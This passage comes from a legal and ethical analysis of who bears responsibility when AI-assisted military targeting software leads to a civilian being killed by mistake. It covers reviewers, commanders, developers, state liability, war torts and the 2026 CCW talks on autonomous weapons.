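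In the reviewer's defence, someone else chose the number of targets, the number of staff and the information on the screen. Devitt argues that people deserve moral blame only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. In her view, poorly informed people are blameless unless they kept themselves uninformed. She calls otherwise good soldiers in untenable positions "cooked apples", to distinguish them from the "bad apples" who kill civilians on purpose. Armed forces should also expect attention to fail, because researchers have studied such lapses since British radar operators began missing signals in the Second World War. Kahn and colleagues add that if staff trust an algorithm too much because they are following standing procedures, the cause lies with senior decision-makers, not with the operator's bias.

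The defence is convincing for a reviewer who used the time available and missed something. It is much weaker for one who had ten minutes and took 20 seconds. A reviewer who gets 20 seconds, knows this is too short and keeps approving falls in between.

Military law generally requires soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An order to work through a queue quickly is not obviously one of these, so few reviewers would feel entitled to refuse it. They can still report the problem and refuse to approve a particular target. Devitt urges personnel to blow the whistle on systems that magnify harm. A reviewer who warns in writing that 20 seconds can't establish anyone's identity shifts much of the responsibility to the commander, who can no longer claim not to have known. The warning excuses the reviewer less if they keep approving targets at the same pace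 for months.

How much a reviewer can fairly be expected to refuse depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejected proposal stays rejected, the reviewer has real power to stop a strike, at least for the 200 outputs in the queue. If another reviewer approves it an hour later, or a superior punishes anyone who falls behind, the reviewer has little real choice. A third button marked "can't tell", which held the proposal until someone found a second source, would make it clearer what an approval means. A reviewer who had that button and still clicked "approve" without checking would have little defence.

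### Judgment at the point of decision

Some soldiers want a person to make the lethal decision no matter how good the software becomes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy position, and he gave permission to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

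Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him that day, but he opposes letting it decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close ground combat, he argues, a soldier has to use context and behaviour to infer what people intend, and software that compares pixels with learned patterns can't do that.

Ramos's own story is weak evidence that human judgment is accurate, since he was an experienced officer with several sources and still got it wrong. It is better evidence about responsibility, because he could answer for the decision. He had heard the reports himself, knew the men who made them and could have told them to hold their fire. In the worked example a person also authorises every strike, so a rule that only required a human to make the decision would change nothing. To answer for the strike as Ramos could, the strike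 officer would need to know that nobody had checked the man's identity, and have the time and authority to find out who he was.

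## Responsibility by other routes: direct guilt, discipline, developers and states

Ramos answered for an order he had given himself. In the worked example, a prosecutor could likewise charge the commander or the configuring officer with setting the threshold, instead of charging the commander over a subordinate's crime. If approving or entering 0.6 was itself criminal, the strike officer's honest mistake would not protect anyone else.

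### Whose attack it was

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that whoever attacks with a weapon that selects its own target performs the act that the crime requires, even if a malfunction sends the weapon to civilians. The malfunction matters only for the mental element. She rejects some scholars' view that such an attack may be the machine's act and not a person's. The worked example is easier, because a human officer ordered the bombing and the software only misidentified the man.

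It is harder to say whether the commander attacked him too. The Rome Statute covers "directing attacks", and Gaeta suggests that "directing" seems to include every step of the decision-making. Additional Protocol I covers making or launching an attack, which seems to her limited to the actual use of violence. On her reading, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC) could argue that approving the release of unreviewed targets was part of directing the strikes that followed. The argument is weaker for the configuring officer, who decided which targets reviewers would see but not what the strike cell would do with the others.

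The Rome Statute also makes the prosecutor's task easier because its crime of attacking civilians is complete once someone directs the attack, whether or not anybody dies. The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that a different setting would have saved the man. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, requires death or serious injury.

Article 25 of the Statute also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if the other person is innocent. The textbook case is a doctor who has an unsuspecting nurse inject a poison. A commander who used the threshold to have civilians killed could therefore be guilty even if the strike officer suspected nothing. But the commander would personally need to have the mental element of the crime.

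### Approving the threshold as a crime

If a commander is charged for approving the threshold, the prosecutor no longer has to tie the commander's knowledge to a single strike, so the near-certainty of a weekly error becomes relevant. A commander who knew the error rate could hardly claim not to have foreseen that wrong targets would get through.

Under the Galić approach, which accepts recklessness, this could be enough to convict the commander who left four reviewers idle to keep up the number of strikes. It would not be enough to convict the careful commander, who foresaw the same errors but had no better option. The court would so have to examine the staffing, the tempo and the alternatives.

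The ICC would probably acquit even the reckless commander for lack of intent, since a commander who tolerates strikes on the wrong targets would still prefer to hit the right ones. But Gaeta thinks that someone who attacks again with a weapon that has already hit unintended targets could have the necessary intent. That is plausible for a weapon that fails often, but if one error in 80 were enough to establish intent, most users of imperfect weapons would be war criminals.

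A prosecutor might instead call the practice indiscriminate. Additional Protocol I defines indiscriminate attacks to include those not directed at a specific military objective and those that use a method that cannot be directed at one. The strike in the worked example targeted a particular man at a particular address, and a method that is right 79 times in 80 can plainly be directed. The charge would be much stronger if half of the released targets were wrong. Even then, Gaeta concludes that if the attacker did not intend to hit civilians, the ICC can apparently punish an indiscriminate attack only if it was disproportionate and took place in an international conflict.

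Ordering is a separate basis for guilt. In the Blaškić appeal, the judges held that a person is liable for ordering an act while aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out. This rule could apply to the commander but not to the configuring officer, who has no authority over the strike cell. In the original example, the commander is not liable for ordering because the strike officer committed no crime and the commander foresaw errors, not crimes. The rule would apply to a commander who told the cell to ignore analysts' objections.

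### Failing to stop the strike

People who let an attack continue are harder to charge than people who start one, because the war crimes concerning unlawful attacks describe positive acts (Opinio Juris). Marta Bo's earlier Opinio Juris post, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), nevertheless focuses on failures to stop a system, because autonomy makes it hard to prove what the system's user foresaw at the start.

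Bo (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines whether a user who fails to suspend an attack can be guilty of the attack itself. She relies on the doctrine of commission by omission, under which someone who has a duty to prevent a harm but does nothing can be guilty of causing it, like a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown. Additional Protocol I gives the doctrine some support, since it obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act despite a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because its drafters could not agree on one.

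This route does not require a guilty subordinate. Suppose an analyst calls the commander while the aircraft is still ten minutes from the house to say that the man is a schoolteacher. The commander believes the analyst but lets the strike go ahead to avoid a bad weekly report. The strike officer doesn't know about the call and is innocent. The commander had the duty and the power to cancel the strike and knew who would die, so a conviction for the attack would be fair if the court accepts liability by omission. A configuring officer who took the same call could only pass the message on, and might be guilty if they failed to do so.

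But this route does not cover the choice of threshold. The duty to cancel an attack arises when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and nobody has looked at an unreviewed output closely enough for that to become apparent.

### "Digital co-perpetrators"

Scharf and Bazzy propose to hold more people criminally responsible by treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" without charging it. The developers, procurement officers, operators and commanders who knowingly contributed to its use would then be accessories to the resulting crimes.

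Scharf and Bazzy's main precedent is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory rather than a principal, finding that he had supplied weapons and support to the attackers, knowing what they intended. Scharf and Bazzy see a parallel with decision-support software, which makes killing possible but doesn't kill anyone itself, and with its suppliers. They also argue that accessory liability would stop suppliers from staying ignorant of how the system works.

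The parallel with Katanga fails on the most important point, common purpose. The rule used against him, Article 25(3)(d), applies to crimes by a group acting with a common purpose. The attackers at Bogoro meant to kill civilians, but nobody in the worked example had that purpose. Calling the software a co-perpetrator doesn't change this, since Scharf and Bazzy accept that it has no legal personality and no intent of its own. Because the strike officer made an honest mistake, there is still no crime for anyone to have assisted.

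Scharf and Bazzy's argument about ignorance is also doubtful, because a rule that punishes knowing contributions gives a cautious developer a reason to know less. They partly avoid this problem by extending liability to people who "should have known", but Article 25(3)(d) requires an intentional contribution, made either with the aim of furthering the group's criminal purpose or with knowledge of its intention to commit the crime.

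Scharf and Bazzy are more persuasive when they criticise a stricter alternative, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake's proposal to hold participants in an AI-assisted military system liable without proof of individual intent. Williams and Westlake rely on the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal that makes members of a criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, that the Rome Statute does not include it, and that the court for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia found no basis for it in customary law as of 1975. One could add that the doctrine requires a criminal plan, and running a targeting headquarters in wartime is not one.

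### Dereliction of duty

Military discipline avoids most of these problems because it concerns how people did their jobs. In the United States, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it wilfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency" (inefficiency without a reasonable excuse). The duty can come from a regulation, an order, a standard operating procedure or the customs of the service.

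A dereliction charge requires neither a war crime nor a death. Dereliction through simple neglect carries up to three months' confinement, or up to 18 months if it results in death or grievous bodily harm. Wilful dereliction with that result carries up to two years. If prosecutors can't prove that wider review would have saved the man, they can therefore still bring the basic charge, but the maximum sentence is lower.

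A configuring officer who was ordered to test the threshold but entered 0.6 without doing so would be an obvious defendant. So would a commander who signed a certificate without reading it, or a strike officer who skipped a required identity check. The reviewer in this case never received the proposal, and so neglected nothing. If the headquarters had no rule about testing or checking, the prosecutor would have to find the duty in custom, and there is little custom about review thresholds. Writing the rule down beforehand therefore guides the staff and also creates a duty that a court-martial can enforce.

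The Manual for Courts-Martial excuses people who fail through ineptitude despite a genuine effort. This could cover an officer with no training in statistics who honestly misreads the test results and chooses a bad threshold. The better charge would then be against whoever gave that officer the job, if they knew or should have known that the officer lacked the training.

James Kraska, of the US Naval War College, defends command accountability in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021). Under this principle, which is broader than criminal command responsibility, commanders answer to their superiors for everything their forces do, including their use of AI weapons. They can lose a post or a promotion without having committed a crime. Kraska sees no gap in responsibility, because every weapon is in some commander's charge.

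Kraska is right that somebody is always in charge, but that person may be accountable on paper and still face no consequences. The armed forces decide whether to discipline their own members, and after the Kabul strike they punished nobody. The victims usually have no part in the process and may never learn the result. Command accountability can also be too harsh, since a navy-style rule could end a careful commander's career. Removing someone who did nothing wrong from command is easier to justify than imprisoning them, but it may lead other officers to avoid posts where errors come to light.

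### Making the superior's failure a separate offence

Another proposal is to punish superiors for a separate offence of failing to supervise, instead of convicting them of their subordinates' crimes. Germany already does this in part. Under section 14 of its Code of Crimes against International Law, a commander who fails to supervise a subordinate properly faces up to five years in prison if the failure was intentional and up to three if it was negligent.

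The German offence addresses the complaint that command responsibility turns carelessness into murder, because commanders are convicted and sentenced for what they themselves did. But it still requires a subordinate to have committed an international crime that the commander could have foreseen and prevented, so it would not apply to the original worked example.

Legislators would have to go further and drop the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime. The offence might be releasing targets for attack with gross disregard for whether they were civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander controlled the release, that a careful commander would have seen an unacceptable risk, and that this commander fell far below that standard. If the offence did not require a death, it would work like the law on drunk driving, which applies whether or not the driver hits anyone.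 A commander would be equally guilty whether the strike killed civilians or was called off because of bad weather.

The main objection is again that there is no agreed standard, like the blood-alcohol limit for drivers, for the outputs that a headquarters releases. Requiring gross negligence reduces this problem, because a commander who left reviewers idle despite known errors would be guilty under any sensible standard. One who sampled too few outputs might not be guilty but could still be disciplined.

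The offence should also cover whoever set the threshold. If it covered only superiors, a commander who left that decision to a staff expert could blame the expert, who would not be covered because they command nobody.

### Developers and integrators

A developer builds the software. An integrator, often another company, connects it to a force's databases and may choose its default settings. Either could have set the review threshold at 0.6 before any officer saw the system.

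Gaeta doubts that programmers can ordinarily commit war crimes through a system's failures, since they usually work in peacetime and their work has no connection to a particular armed conflict. According to Gaeta's summary, Bo argues instead that programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with the law and keep some control over it after someone else switches it on. They could therefore be responsible if they understood and could foresee the risk of a crime. The two positions are closer when a company updates its targeting software during a war, as Palantir did after Minab, because the engineers who write the update are hardly working in peacetime.

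Causation is also hard to establish, because months may pass between the developer's choice and the strike, and the commander and the strike officer both make decisions in the meantime. Courts sometimes treat a later person's free decision as breaking the causal link. Bo expects them to rely on whether the developer could have foreseen the outcome, but warns that an opaque model may make that test impossible to apply. Scharf and Bazzy add that if the system has changed since the strike, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what it did.

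None of this would protect a developer who hid a test showing that the risk score failed for some group of people. Hiding the test makes the harm foreseeable and means the officers who relied on the score did not make an informed decision. But it doesn't show that the developer wanted civilians to die, so a fraud case over the false test results would be much easier to win than a war crimes case.

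Article 36 obliges states to review new weapons. Gaeta raises the possibility that courts could also treat this as a duty of the individuals involved, so that a serious failure to review could be a crime. She describes the idea as unexplored. It would apply to officials and perhaps engineers, but inadequately reviewing a weapon is not currently a war crime in itself.

The relatives could try to sue the company, but US law gives military contractors strong protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A developer that disclosed the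 error rate and delivered the threshold the Pentagon had approved would probably be protected, but it would lose this defence if it had hidden the test.

An even closer parallel to the worked example began in July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It applied the rule that makes the government immune from suits over wartime combat activities, and extended that protection to the contractors. The judges reasoned that those who use force in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they target, even those they target by mistake. Under that reasoning, the family in the worked example would have no claim against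 the developer, however poor the software was.

### When the state must pay

A claim against the state does not require finding a guilty individual. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible "for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The commander's three subordinates are all members of the armed forces, so the strike is the state's act.

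Bérénice Boutin has argued that attribution requires human conduct that caused the breach, and that AI can weaken this link. She thinks an operator who can hardly disagree with a recommendation from decision-support software has a tenuous link to the result, so she looks instead to the people in the chain of command who decided to use the system. For weapons that act without any possibility of intervention, she finds the human link too weak and suggests treating the weapon as an agent under the state's direction.

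Gaeta replies that the rules on attribution require no causal link. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted them, treated attribution as a legal operation. A soldier's conduct counts as the state's because the soldier was performing a function of the state, however the breach came about. Gaeta's answer is simpler and closer to the drafting history. It also prevents a state from pleading that its software did something nobody could predict. The dispute doesn't change the result in the worked example, because Boutin would also attribute the strike to the state, through the commander who approved the system.

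The state's liability depends on whether the strike broke the law. Gaeta cites scholars, including Jain and Marko Milanović, who think the rules on targeting implicitly allow for honest and reasonable mistakes. If they are right, a state whose officers acted reasonably owes the family nothing. Gaeta thinks such mistakes do not affect whether the state violated many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. Under her view, the state would be liable even with the careful commander in charge. Under the other view, the relatives would need evidence about the threshold, the error rate and the staffing, and the state keeps nearly all of it secret.

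Enforcement is weak in either case. States normally bring such claims against each other, so a family may have nobody to bring one if its government is unwilling or has just lost the war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from suits in Italian courts, even over war crimes its troops committed in the Second World War.

### War torts

*War Torts* proposes compensation as a form of accountability for deaths in which no one committed a crime. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents encouraged courts to develop modern tort law, the civil law of compensation for injuries. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of humanitarian law for which the state is liable, regardless of its soldiers' state of mind.

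The idea first covered only autonomous weapons. In the worked example a person ordered every strike, so the state could escape liability by denying that any such weapon was involved. In a 2022 article, also called "War Torts", Crootof dropped the limit and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. Under this strict liability rule, a claimant must prove the harm and who caused it, but not fault. The man's relatives would have to show that the state's bomb killed him and that he was a civilian, but they would not need to know that a threshold existed.

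Strict liability for a state is far less troubling than the strict criminal liability that Williams and Westlake want, because nobody goes to prison. States may object that they would have to pay even for lawful attacks in which they took every precaution. A reasonable answer is that they chose the attack and expected to benefit from it, while the family did neither. A more practical worry is that an enemy could increase what the attacker owes by hiding among civilians, so the rules would need some way to share liability in such cases.

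No treaty establishes this system. Scharf and Bazzy think states are unlikely to accept binding rules they see as a threat to national security. They also report that some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken them.

### Compensation without a culprit

The airliner case shows that a state can compensate victims' families without any finding that someone did wrong. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability. The navy had punished nobody, and the ship's captain had received a medal for his period in command. No American court would have awarded the families this money, but they waited eight years for it.

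Compensation may be enough for some relatives. It can support children who have lost their parents, and a no-fault system can pay quickly because nobody has to prove what happened inside a headquarters. An official who doesn't fear prosecution may also be more willing to explain the mistake. Other relatives want an admission, or the name of the person responsible, and may see the money as an attempt to buy their silence.

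The deterrent effect of compensation depends on who pays it. In the illustrative week, catching one more error would take about 17 hours of review, which would cost about $1,000 if a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. A headquarters that had to pay more than that for every wrong strike would save money by hiring the reviewers, leaving aside the effects of delayed strikes. Even modest compensation could therefore change the review threshold, provided that every family claims and the money comes out of the headquarters' own budget. If only one family in fifty succeeds, the payment would have to exceed $50,000. If the treasury pays, the commander may not notice the expense.

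A price can also replace a sense of obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, lateness increased, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. An armed force that pays compensation might likewise come to see civilian deaths as an expense it had covered. Scharf and Bazzy quote the late UN investigator Christof Heyns, who warned that deterrence and prevention suffer "without the promise of accountability". Compensation is safest when it supplements discipline and prosecution, and each payment should trigger an inquiry into the threshold setting that let the error through.

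### What states have agreed

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles for these weapons. Under one, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command. These principles rule out blaming the software, but they don't determine whether the developer, the configuring officer, the commander or the strike officer is responsible.

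In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the resulting draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report that month. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as a definition of such weapons and a first step towards treaty talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the experts' progress but was enough to start negotiating.

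The convention's review conference in November 2026 then failed to start negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument by the halfway point. But decisions require consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, the members settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They dropped an earlier reference to prohibitions and restrictions and left open whether the instrument would be binding. The mandate contains no new rule on who is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong person.

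Even a successful treaty might not have covered the worked example. Scharf and Bazzy observe that the UN experts have concentrated on fully autonomous weapons, whereas with decision-support software a person still gives the final order.

### Which route reaches whom

The table applies the routes to the original example, in which the strike officer made an honest mistake and nobody learned of it in time. "Careless" means careless enough to meet the standard of the relevant offence.

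| Route | Developer | Configuring officer | Commander | Reviewer | Strike officer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct guilt for the attack | Very unlikely | Unlikely, even if reckless | Possible under Galić if reckless; doubtful at the ICC | No | No | Not applicable |
| Ordering | No | No | No, as the strike cell committed no crime | No | No | Not applicable |
| Failing to stop the attack | No | No | No, without a warning in time | No | No, without a warning in time | Not applicable |
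| Accessory to a crime | No guilty principal | No guilty principal | No guilty principal | No | No | Not applicable |
| Dereliction of duty (US) | Rarely, as a civilian | If careless | If careless | No | If careless | Not applicable |
| Separate offence without a subordinate's crime (proposed) | Only if the law names developers | Only if the law covers staff | If grossly careless | No | No | Not applicable |
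| Lawsuit against the contractor (US) | Usually blocked | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| State responsibility | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless the law excuses reasonable mistakes |
| War torts (proposed) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, without proof of fault |
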